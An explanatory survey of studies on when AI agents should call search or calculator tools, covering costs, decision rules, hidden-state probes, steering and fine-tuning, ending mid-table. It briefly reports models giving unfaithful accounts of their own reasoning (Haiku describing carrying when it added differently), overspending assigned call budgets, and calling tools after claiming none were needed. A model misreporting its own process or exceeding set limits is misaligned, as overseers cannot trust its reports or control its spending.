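Reported search times range from a fraction of a second to more than a minute, mainly because some searches return only a list of extracts while others open whole pages. Parallel (2026), a company that sells search to developers, says its own service takes 0.2 to 3 seconds. *Held While Waiting* (2026) used simple web requests as stand-ins for tools and found a median of 0.97 seconds, compared with 4.23 seconds for a call to the model.

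Opening web pages is slow. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search followed by reading the pages took about 80 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for a model call. The science agents in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) took 5 to 114 seconds to visit a page, depending on the model.

*SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Tools accounted for 37 per cent of the agents' total running time on that test.

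Search results also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Anthropic warns that much of the text in these results can be irrelevant to the request. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes a short program that filters the results before they enter the context window.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1. They consider a tool call's need (whether the direct answer falls short), utility (how much the call changes the score) and affordability (whether the gain justifies the cost). If a developer can pay for only *K* calls, it is best to use them on the *K* questions with the largest positive utility.

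The score of the model's direct answer limits how much a tool call can help. If the direct answer scores 0.9 out of 1, a call can raise the score by at most 0.1 but can lower it by up to 0.9. Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. For example, a model may need a detail from a paywalled article, but a search that finds only the abstract has no utility.

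The study covers GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The tools were a calculator and a search tool that returned up to five results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The models could not open the pages. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores on the six tasks and, in brackets, the share of questions on which it chose to call the tool.

| Task | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
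|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: write a paragraph about a named thing (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| InVivoQuery: factual questions from real users (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 |
| BFCL: questions with one short answer (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 |
| GSM-Hard: word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 |
| Products of several numbers (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 |
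| Squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits (calculator) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 |

The calculator clearly helped with long numbers. On the entity task, search barely changed the average, and GPT-5.5 scored the same when it could choose whether to search as when it had no tool, even though it searched on about a third of the questions.

The open models knew less, so search helped them more. Their scores on the entity task were:

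| Model | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

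Mistral never searched, so it got none of the benefit, while Llama always searched. The study probably understates how much search helps a model that can open pages and write at length, because the extracts were short and answers were limited to 512 tokens.

### Calls that make an answer worse

Wu and colleagues sorted the entity scores into three bands: low (up to 0.1), middle (up to 0.9) and high. Of the 500 questions, 350 counted as needing help because GPT-OSS-120B's direct answers scored low or middle. Search moved 154 of these answers (44 per cent) into a higher band. It also moved 48 of the 150 answers that were already high (32 per cent) into a lower band.

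One of the harmed answers was about "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a perfect score. With search, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the two clubs instead and scored 0.58. It also gave 1898 as the year Coventry joined the Football League, a date that appears in none of the extracts printed in the paper.

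The 32 per cent figure probably overstates the harm from search. A fall from 0.91 to 0.89 counts as worse. Some direct answers may also have reached the high band partly by luck, and these would tend to score lower on a second attempt even without search. The same effect could inflate the 44 per cent figure. Comparing two sets of answers that the model wrote without search would show how much of the change is due to chance.

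On BFCL, compulsory search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57. Each answer is marked either right or wrong, so the hindsight score in the table, which is 0.11 above the score without search, means that search corrected a wrong answer on 11 per cent of the questions. Since the total fell by 0.08, search must also have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 19 per cent. An outdated answer key may explain some of these losses. For example, one question is about the richest billionaire in China, and a recent web page may correctly give a different name from the key.

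Calculators can also lower scores. Six of the seven models did worse on the word problems when they had to use one. Llama corrected 10 wrong answers but missed 219 problems it had solved without the calculator. The calculator computes correctly, but the model must still work out the right expression, enter it in the required form and use the result.

### Why hindsight gives a ceiling

Wu and colleagues calculate the best score in hindsight by marking each question's answers with and without a tool call and keeping the better one. A model cannot use this method because it must decide whether to call a tool before it knows either score.

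Luck also raises the hindsight score. Suppose a model gets each question in some set right half the time, whether or not it searches. If the two attempts are independent, at least one will be right 75 per cent of the time, so the hindsight score would be 0.75, although no rule for choosing in advance could do better than 0.50. GPT-5.5's hindsight score of 0.94 on the entity task is therefore an upper limit. It is 0.08 higher than the score for always searching, but better decisions about when to search might add much less than that.

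### The model that marks the answers

On the entity and InVivoQuery tasks, GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them with its own web search. The score is the share of claims it accepts. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with 92.1 to 99.9 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues consider this only a limited check because the reviewers approved almost all the verdicts.

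The marking may favour answers based on search. GPT-4o rejects claims it is uncertain about, and it may confirm a claim copied from a web page more readily than one the model produced from memory. An answer with no claims scores 0, so abstaining counts as a complete failure, much as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The calculator results avoid these problems because a program compares each number with the correct one.

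### When a call is worth its cost

The definitions lead to a simple rule for a single question. Let *p* be the chance that the direct answer is right and *q* the chance that the answer is right after a tool call. Let *V* be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and *c* the full cost of the call, including the fee, the extra tokens and the delay. Compared with a wrong answer, a direct answer is worth *pV* on average, and an answer with the tool is worth *qV* − *c*. The call is therefore worthwhile when

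(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one and a search costs 3 cents in total. The search is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 6 percentage points.

| Question | Direct answer right | Right with search | Value of the gain | After paying for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
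| Hard: when did a journal receive this little-cited paper? | 5% | 85% | 40 cents | +37 cents |
| Easy: at what temperature does gallium melt? | 98% | 99% | 0.5 cents | −2.5 cents |
| Harmful: what is the density of mercury? | 90% | 70% | −10 cents | −13 cents |

In the third case, the search returns pages about the planet Mercury, which is much less dense than the metal, so searching would not be worthwhile even if it were free. The gallium search would become worthwhile if a right answer were worth more than $3, for example if someone were about to use it to set a furnace. When a wrong answer does harm and the model is unlikely to be right with or without a search, abstaining may be better than answering.

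### Three calls for ten questions

Now suppose the same developer can afford only three searches for ten questions, all equally valuable. These chances are also invented.

| Question, in order of arrival | Direct answer right | Right with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Melting point of gallium | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| 2. Density of mercury | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| 3. Date a journal received a little-cited paper | 5% | 85% | 80 |
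| 4. Number of known moons of Saturn | 30% | 95% | 65 |
| 5. Detail from an article behind a paywall | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 6. Melting point of a rare compound | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| 7. Period of a small pendulum swing | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 8. Year of a famous paper | 90% | 97% | 7 |
| 9. Side-effect rate in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% | 40 |
| 10. A difficult derivation | 40% | 42% | 2 |

The best choice is to search for questions 3, 4 and 6. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of right answers under different policies:

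| Policy | Searches | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 4.98 |
| Search for the first three questions | 3 | 5.59 |
| Search where the direct answer is least likely to be right | 3 | 6.38 |
| Search where the gain is largest | 3 | 6.98 |
| Search wherever the gain exceeds 6 points | 5 | 7.45 |
| Always search | 10 | 7.33 |

Choosing which questions to search by need works fairly well but wastes a search on the paywalled article. Without the three-search limit, the rule for single questions selects five searches and gives a better result than searching every time, with half as many searches.

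A real model has to estimate these chances. It also receives the questions one at a time, so it has to choose whether to search on question 1 before it receives questions 3, 4 and 6. It could instead use a fixed threshold. Here, searching only when the gain is at least 50 points would pick the right three questions, but a different set would need a different threshold.

### Errors in both directions

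Wu and colleagues repeated the entity task with the search engine Perplexity. Search would have improved GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 173 questions, but the model searched on only 79 of them. Another 65 searches, 45 per cent of its total, brought no improvement.

Most models used the calculator too often. Gemma used it for every product of several numbers, although the model could get 42 per cent of them right unaided. When squaring long numbers, Mistral skipped 305 of the 656 calls that would have helped and made 204 calls that did not help.

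Asking a model whether it needs help is not a reliable solution. The replies changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after stating that it needed no help. (A probe trained on the models' hidden states predicted need better than most models' own replies did.)

Models were also poor at keeping to a budget. Wu and colleagues gave them an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and told them the price of a call and how many calls they had made. Most models overspent even when the prompt also stated how many calls remained, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often did so at prices above $50, when the budget allowed fewer than 200 calls. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none controlled how many calls it made.

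The models also chose poorly which questions to use their calls on. This part of the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ideal allocation uses the results of all 500 questions, while the models saw one at a time. That does not explain why they made too many calls, but software can prevent this. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of searches per turn, and any direct search beyond it returns an error. This cap does not help the model pick the right questions.

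### Reasons to search more often

Wu and colleagues' own results give some support to searching every time. Across seven models and three search tasks, compulsory search scored higher than letting the model choose in 6 of 21 comparisons, the same to two decimal places in 12, and lower in 3. A developer who cares only about accuracy would usually lose little by making such a model search every time. The case for always using a calculator is weaker, given the results on word problems.

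Small models can gain more from searching because they recall less. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) reports that small models trained to search performed about as well as Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The trained 1.7-billion-weight model made 2.5 searches and took 3.1 seconds per question, while Qwen3-32B took 10.3 seconds. The documents were in a local index, so each search was much faster than a web search.

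Some search prices have also fallen. Google charged developers $35 per 1,000 searches when it introduced the service (The Decoder, *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*) and now charges $14. Anthropic's price was already $10 in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API*). Parallel now charges $1 to $5. Lower fees make searches worthwhile even when the gains are small, but they do not reduce the cost of reading the results or make harmful searches useful.

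A source can be valuable even when the model would have answered correctly from memory. A chemist writing a paper needs a reference for gallium's melting point, and readers can check a cited value more easily than an uncited one. The decision rule can account for this by adding the source's value to the gain in accuracy. In the invented example, a source worth more than 2.5 cents would justify the gallium search. Google tells developers that citations "build user trust". That trust is deserved only if the cited page supports the claim, and Fan and colleagues found that cited pages often do not.

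A medical mistake can do harm worth far more than the price of a search. If a wrong dose would cause harm equivalent to $1,000, a 3-cent search pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that error by 0.003 percentage points. Search also substantially reduced hallucinated claims about medical guidelines in tests by Fan and colleagues, which is a good reason to search by default in medicine. But high stakes also make a misleading result more harmful. A search that made a wrong dose 1 percentage point more likely would add an average of $10 in harm. Wu and colleagues counted all errors equally in their scores, so their study doesn't measure how much worse a missed tool call is in medicine than elsewhere.

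### Instructions that tell assistants when to search

In 2024, Google offered developers a rule with an explicit threshold. Its announcement explained that not every query needs a search, which adds cost and delay. The system gave each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how much it was likely to benefit from a search, and searched if the score reached the threshold, which was 0.3 unless the developer changed it. Google published some examples:

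| Prompt | Score | Search at a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | No |
| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Yes |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | Yes |
| Who won the latest Formula 1 grand prix? | 0.97 | Yes |

Google said the model could rely on its own knowledge for the toy question, but the default threshold would have triggered a search. It advised developers to sort a sample of their own prompts by score and choose a suitable threshold. According to Google's 2026 guide, the model itself decides whether a search can improve the answer, and the developer pays for each query it makes.

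Breunig (2025), in *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, found that an earlier version of Anthropic's instructions for its Claude app told Claude to search only with the user's approval, while a later one encouraged it to search straight away if necessary. Outsiders cannot easily follow such changes because Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the app's current instructions, used in some chats with web search turned off. For Claude 4, Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had to rely on leaked text for the instructions about tools.

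Anthropic's developer guide gives more detail about when Claude searches. It lists questions about recent events, current prices and statistics, and details about people or organisations that may have changed, as well as explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts, mathematics and the fundamentals of science.

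The list omits rare facts that never change. The melting point of a compound described in a single paper is as stable as that of gallium, but a model is much less likely to recall it. Developers can add instructions that make Claude search more readily. For example, a developer building an assistant for chemists could tell it to look up the properties of any uncommon compound.

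## Measurements inside models of what they know

Models skip searches that would help and make others that don't, and their statements about whether they need help are unreliable. Their hidden states may be a better guide to when they need it. If these states contain a signal that the model cannot recall a fact, a developer could use it to make the model abstain or call a tool before it states a falsehood.

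### Reading hidden states and changing them

Each layer of a language model computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token. To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at a chosen point, and label each question by whether the model answered it correctly. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a separate weight and adds the products. Training sets these weights so that the total is high for one label and low for the other.

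In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers, and a probe has the weights 2 and −1. A question about gallium's melting point might produce the state (0.2, 0.7), which scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3. A question about an obscure compound might produce (0.8, 0.3), which scores 1.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe predicts failure only on the second question. The weights also define a direction, (2, −1), and moving any state in that direction raises its score.

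A successful probe shows only a correlation. To test for cause, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs, either by adding a multiple of a direction, which is called steering, or by removing the direction. If the model then declines a question that it would otherwise have answered, the change caused the refusal. Careful researchers repeat the test with random directions, because any large disturbance might alter the answer.

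### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions appeared almost only with known names and others almost only with unknown ones, most clearly in the middle layers. One direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

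Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer. In one case, the model invented an answer to a question it had declined without steering, about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

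The additions were about twice as large as the hidden states, so they show the effect of a strong intervention rather than the direction's normal role. Removing the "unknown" direction, which is a better test of that role, greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a familiarity signal by itself, and post-training teaches the model to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

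### A refusal that familiarity switches off

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They traced how features, which are recognisable patterns in a model's internal activity, strengthen or suppress one another. In their account, Haiku declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names suppress this group.

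Haiku replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed this refusal and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened those features for the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

A half-familiar name can cause the same kind of error without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they blocked the refusal even though Haiku apparently could not recall a paper by him. Haiku gave a plausible title from his field instead. When the researchers suppressed the features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also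 declined, without intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

This may explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested abstained more often on invented papers than on rare ones. A rare paper's title or author could be just familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but nobody has tested this by measuring familiarity features on those questions.

Anthropic's account is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths far above normal.

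A follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the tests beyond English and reports that different languages share some of the entity features, mostly in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked despite this error. The model can therefore register an entity as familiar and still give a wrong answer about it.

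### How a model adds two numbers

The same Anthropic study traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked like a memorised table, giving 5 as the last digit when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Later features combined the two results into 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This suggests how a model can make arithmetic errors that a calculator would not. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been off by ten. With longer numbers, more digits of the estimate can be wrong. But the researchers traced a correct sum, so this explanation of errors is an inference from their account.

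Haiku used the same addition features when it completed references. For a paper in volume 36 of *Polymer*, it in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998. A model can therefore work out a plausible year without recalling the paper, and an error in the sum would give the reference the wrong year.

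When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. A model's statement that it can answer without a tool may also fail to reflect what happens when it answers.

### Predicting need before the model answers

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict when a model needs a tool. The researchers wrote tasks involving calculations, facts and step-by-step procedures, at three levels of difficulty. The calculations ranged from simple sums to arithmetic with trillions. The hard factual questions were about invented entities and events, so that no model could have learned the answers.

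Sun and colleagues first had six open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, attempt every task without tools. They labeled a task as needing the tool if the model failed it. They trained each probe on 900 of these results to predict the label from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and then tested the probe on 2,250 other tasks.

The probe's results are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs the tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two tasks that need the tool, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two that don't. Pairing each task that needs the tool with each that doesn't makes four pairs. The probe ranks three of them correctly but puts 0.4 below 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75.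 Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The six probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. These scores are high partly because some pairs are easy to rank, such as a small sum and a calculation with trillions. On tasks of medium difficulty alone, the AUROCs were 0.83 to 0.91, still far better than guessing.

The probes may partly respond to visible signs of difficulty, such as the length of the numbers. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B answered 82.2 per cent of tasks correctly when guided by this probe, compared with 84.8 per cent when guided by the probe trained on its own failures. The small difference suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the particular model's limits, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out the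 influence of visible signs of difficulty.

### Steering with an opening sentence

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response. If the probe predicted that the model didn't need a tool, the software inserted "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it inserted "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continued from that sentence and could still do the opposite. The extra computation took less than a millisecond.

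The table compares this method, at a threshold of 0.5, with letting the model choose.

| Model | Correct, own choice | Correct, with probe | Change in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

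On average, the method cut tool calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. But accuracy fell by 9.8 points for one Llama model and rose by 5.2 for the other, so a developer would have to test the method on the model in question. Still, the method was much more selective than an instruction to use tools sparingly, which cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

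The probe also did better than the model's own assessment. When Qwen3-4B made about 0.76 tool calls per task, it got 90.4 per cent right when the probe chose the opening sentence. It got 87.1 per cent right when the choice depended on asking the model whether it could manage without tools.

### The gap between knowing and calling

Models often choose badly when to use a tool, even though their hidden states predict the need well. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to locate this failure in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and the 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA test with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least one of ten attempts without it. By this strict standard, a model that answered correctly nine times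 out of ten still needed the tool.

The models' choices did not match their needs on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Facts: needless calls | Facts: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
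| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

No single bias explains these errors. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but missed more searches than it wasted.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. In the last layers, just before the model produces its first token, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Moving a hidden state along one direction barely changes its score on the other, so a strong sign of need does not by itself make a call more likely.

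Cheng and colleagues then compared the actual need, the need probe's prediction and the model's action for each question. In most mismatches, the probe predicted the need correctly but the model made the wrong choice. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that the model encodes the need but does not act on it.

The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the name suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles. Researchers also trained the need probe on the correct labels, so a more accurate probe would lead this method to attribute more of the errors to the step between knowing a tool is needed and calling it. A probe can predict the need from the hidden states, but this doesn't establish that the model itself has recognized it.

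Cheng and colleagues provide causal evidence for only one of the two directions. Steering hidden states along the "call" direction corrected 94.5 to 100 per cent of the wrong choices on arithmetic and 66.2 to 99.1 per cent on facts. They did not run this test for the "need" direction, and they acknowledge that their evidence for it is only correlational.

The need probe can be useful even if the model does not use the signal. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked the tool call according to the probe's prediction, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on arithmetic, but only from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on facts. The probe was less accurate on facts, probably because a long calculation looks difficult while an obscure question can look easy. The experiment did not measure whether the final answers improved.

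### Why utility is harder to predict than need

For each of their six open models, Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that read the last layer's hidden state, to predict whether the model needed to search. The probes predicted this better than most models' own replies did, and the improvement was largest for small models. Mistral never searched when left to choose. When the probe controlled its searches, it searched for 73 per cent of the entity questions, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

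The estimator did not always help. On the word problems, it raised Mistral's use of the calculator from 5 to 43 per cent of questions, but Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Calling the calculator made the answers worse, even though Mistral may well have needed help with those problems.

Avoiding such calls requires an estimate of utility. Wu and colleagues also trained estimators for utility, but these brought only small and inconsistent improvements. Unlike need, utility partly depends on the tool's output, which does not exist when the estimator reads the hidden state. Telling the model what the tool does didn't reliably help, since a general description of a search engine contains no information about what a particular search will return.

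### Detecting faulty calls

A probe can also check a tool call after the model writes it and before the application runs it. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect faulty calls from the model's hidden states at the function's name, its inputs and the closing bracket. Most of the calls were for everyday calculations, such as loan payments, and a call counted as faulty if it differed from a reference call.

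| Model | Faulty calls caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 34% |

For Qwen-7B, two out of three alarms were false. A simpler check was to have the model write the call three times and compare the results. This caught 79 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's faulty calls with almost no false alarms, but it takes several times as much computation. The probe is therefore most attractive where speed matters more than catching every fault.

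Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, report better detection in six open models. They looked for three kinds of error, which were calls made when no suitable tool was available, omitted calls, and calls with wrong inputs. The AUROC was about 0.9 to 1.0 for the first two errors and 0.86 to 0.90 for wrong inputs. For the first two, they kept only prompts on which the model made the same choice in all eight attempts, so they left out the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to predict.

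Ke and colleagues used a probe to detect the failures from the activity of selected neurons, which are individual units in the network. Randomly chosen sets of the same size detected them almost as well. Changing the neurons that the probe weighted most heavily affected the model's behaviour no more than changing control neurons did. The information was apparently spread so widely that reading it from particular neurons did not identify the ones behind the decision.

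Ke and colleagues had more success with directions built from the neurons that contributed most to the hidden states. In Qwen3-4B, steering one way reduced the rate of calls to non-existent tools from 53.4 per cent to zero, and steering the other way raised it to 88.6 per cent. Steering never corrected wrong inputs, though a probe could detect them.

They then combined detection and steering, changing the hidden states only when a probe predicted a failure. Averaged over the six models, calls made without a suitable tool fell from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent, while correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. Steering every prompt to suppress calls had often reduced useful calls too.

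### New questions and other models

A probe may work less well on questions unlike those it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues applied their Qwen3-4B probe to six existing sets of factual questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Many scientific questions combine recall, calculation and judgement, so a probe trained on questions about sums and capital cities could fail on them.

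Results can also change when another team repeats the measurement. Ke and colleagues rebuilt Sun and colleagues' probe and obtained an AUROC of 0.880 on the original tasks with Qwen3-4B, compared with the 0.948 that Sun and colleagues had reported for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The difference suggests that the exact figure depends on the model and the set-up, but it is not a clear failure to replicate because the two teams used different versions of the model.

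Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the hidden states of commercial models such as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's study of Haiku is an exception, since the company could examine its own model. Larger and newer models may represent the limits of their knowledge more or less clearly, and evidence from small models is not enough to determine which.

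Developers can retrain a probe for their own model and questions in seconds, once they know whether the model fails on a few hundred questions. Sun and colleagues did this for the six sets of factual questions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. It was lowest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, and the retrained probe did worse there than the original.

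## Training models to choose between answering and calling a tool

Training can change a model's choices directly, whereas a probe corrects them through extra software that reads the model's hidden states. Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, so researchers have to build a list of correct choices from the model's own successes and failures.

SMART, an early method from Qian and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes a model on worked solutions that use tools only for the steps where memory is unlikely to be enough. In *Adapting While Learning*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025) go further by testing the model on each question first. They also try to teach it the answers, so that it needs the tool less often.

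### How Adapting While Learning works

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its tools are a physics engine, programs that solve equations for heat flow and diffusion, and neural networks that imitate a climate model and an epidemic model. For general mathematics and science questions, the tool is Python code. Training has four steps:

1. A prompt forces the model to use the tools on every training question. The software records the calls, which form the tool trace, and the model writes a solution from the results.
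2. Fine-tuning trains the model to write that solution directly from the question, with no tools available.
3. The model answers each training question several times without tools. If its share of correct answers exceeds a threshold, the question counts as easy, and otherwise as hard.
4. A new prompt offers the tools but lets the model decide. Fine-tuning then trains it to write the direct solution for easy questions and the tool trace for hard ones.

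Lyu and colleagues re-sort the questions at the start of each pass through the data, because questions that were hard for the model may have become easy.

One of their questions asks how much the temperature in Ewo, a town in the Republic of the Congo, would change in 2068 if carbon dioxide emissions were 25 per cent lower than in a given scenario. The four options are −0.13, −0.17, −0.10 and −0.06 °C. In an example without tools, the model listed the steps for running a climate model, wrote that it had no access to one, and chose −0.06 as a "placeholder answer".

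With tools, the model looked up the town's latitude and longitude and ran the climate simulator twice. The simulator returned 27.5227 °C with the lower emissions and 27.6925 °C without them. The difference is about 0.17 °C, so the second option is correct. The model then wrote a short solution that gave the coordinates, both temperatures and the subtraction.

In step 2, the model learns to produce this text, including both temperatures, without calling any tools. If it then usually picks −0.17 unaided, the question is easy and the direct solution remains the training target. If not, step 4 trains the model to request the coordinates and run the simulator.

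### The combined loss

Fine-tuning reduces a quantity called the loss. For one example, the loss is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the target text. It falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as *P* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Lyu and colleagues add three averages:

loss = average over all questions of −log *P*(solution | question, no-tools prompt)
+ average over easy questions of −log *P*(solution | question, choice prompt)
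+ average over hard questions of −log *P*(tool trace | question, choice prompt)

The first average covers step 2 and includes the hard questions, so the model continues to train on them. The other two cover step 4. If the Ewo question is hard, the model learns to write the solution when the prompt forbids tools and to call the simulator when the prompt allows either.

In preliminary experiments, Lyu and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of training instead of adding their losses together, and performance on easy questions dropped significantly. They think knowledge learned under one prompt did not carry over well to the other.

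### Scoring the choice

To score a model's decisions, Lyu and colleagues calculate its tool-usage accuracy:

½ × (easy questions answered directly ÷ all easy questions + hard questions with a tool call ÷ all hard questions)

A model that always calls a tool scores 50 per cent, or ½ × (0 + 1), as does a model that never calls one, with ½ × (1 + 0). Only a model that distinguishes easy from hard questions can do better.

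The heat and diffusion test had 120 questions. According to the published percentages, the trained model could answer 90 of them without tools. When it had the choice, it answered 78 of those 90 directly and called the tool for 14 of the other 30. Its score was therefore ½ × (78/90 + 14/30), or 66.7 per cent. A simple count of sensible choices would give (78 + 14)/120, or 77 per cent, but a model that never called the tool would get 75 per cent by the same count.

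The formula measures only the need for a tool, so it counts a call on a hard question as a good choice even if the tool returns nothing useful.

### Results on six sets of questions

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML. MATH contains competition problems for school students, and SciBench contains college science problems.

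| Test questions | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, forced tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
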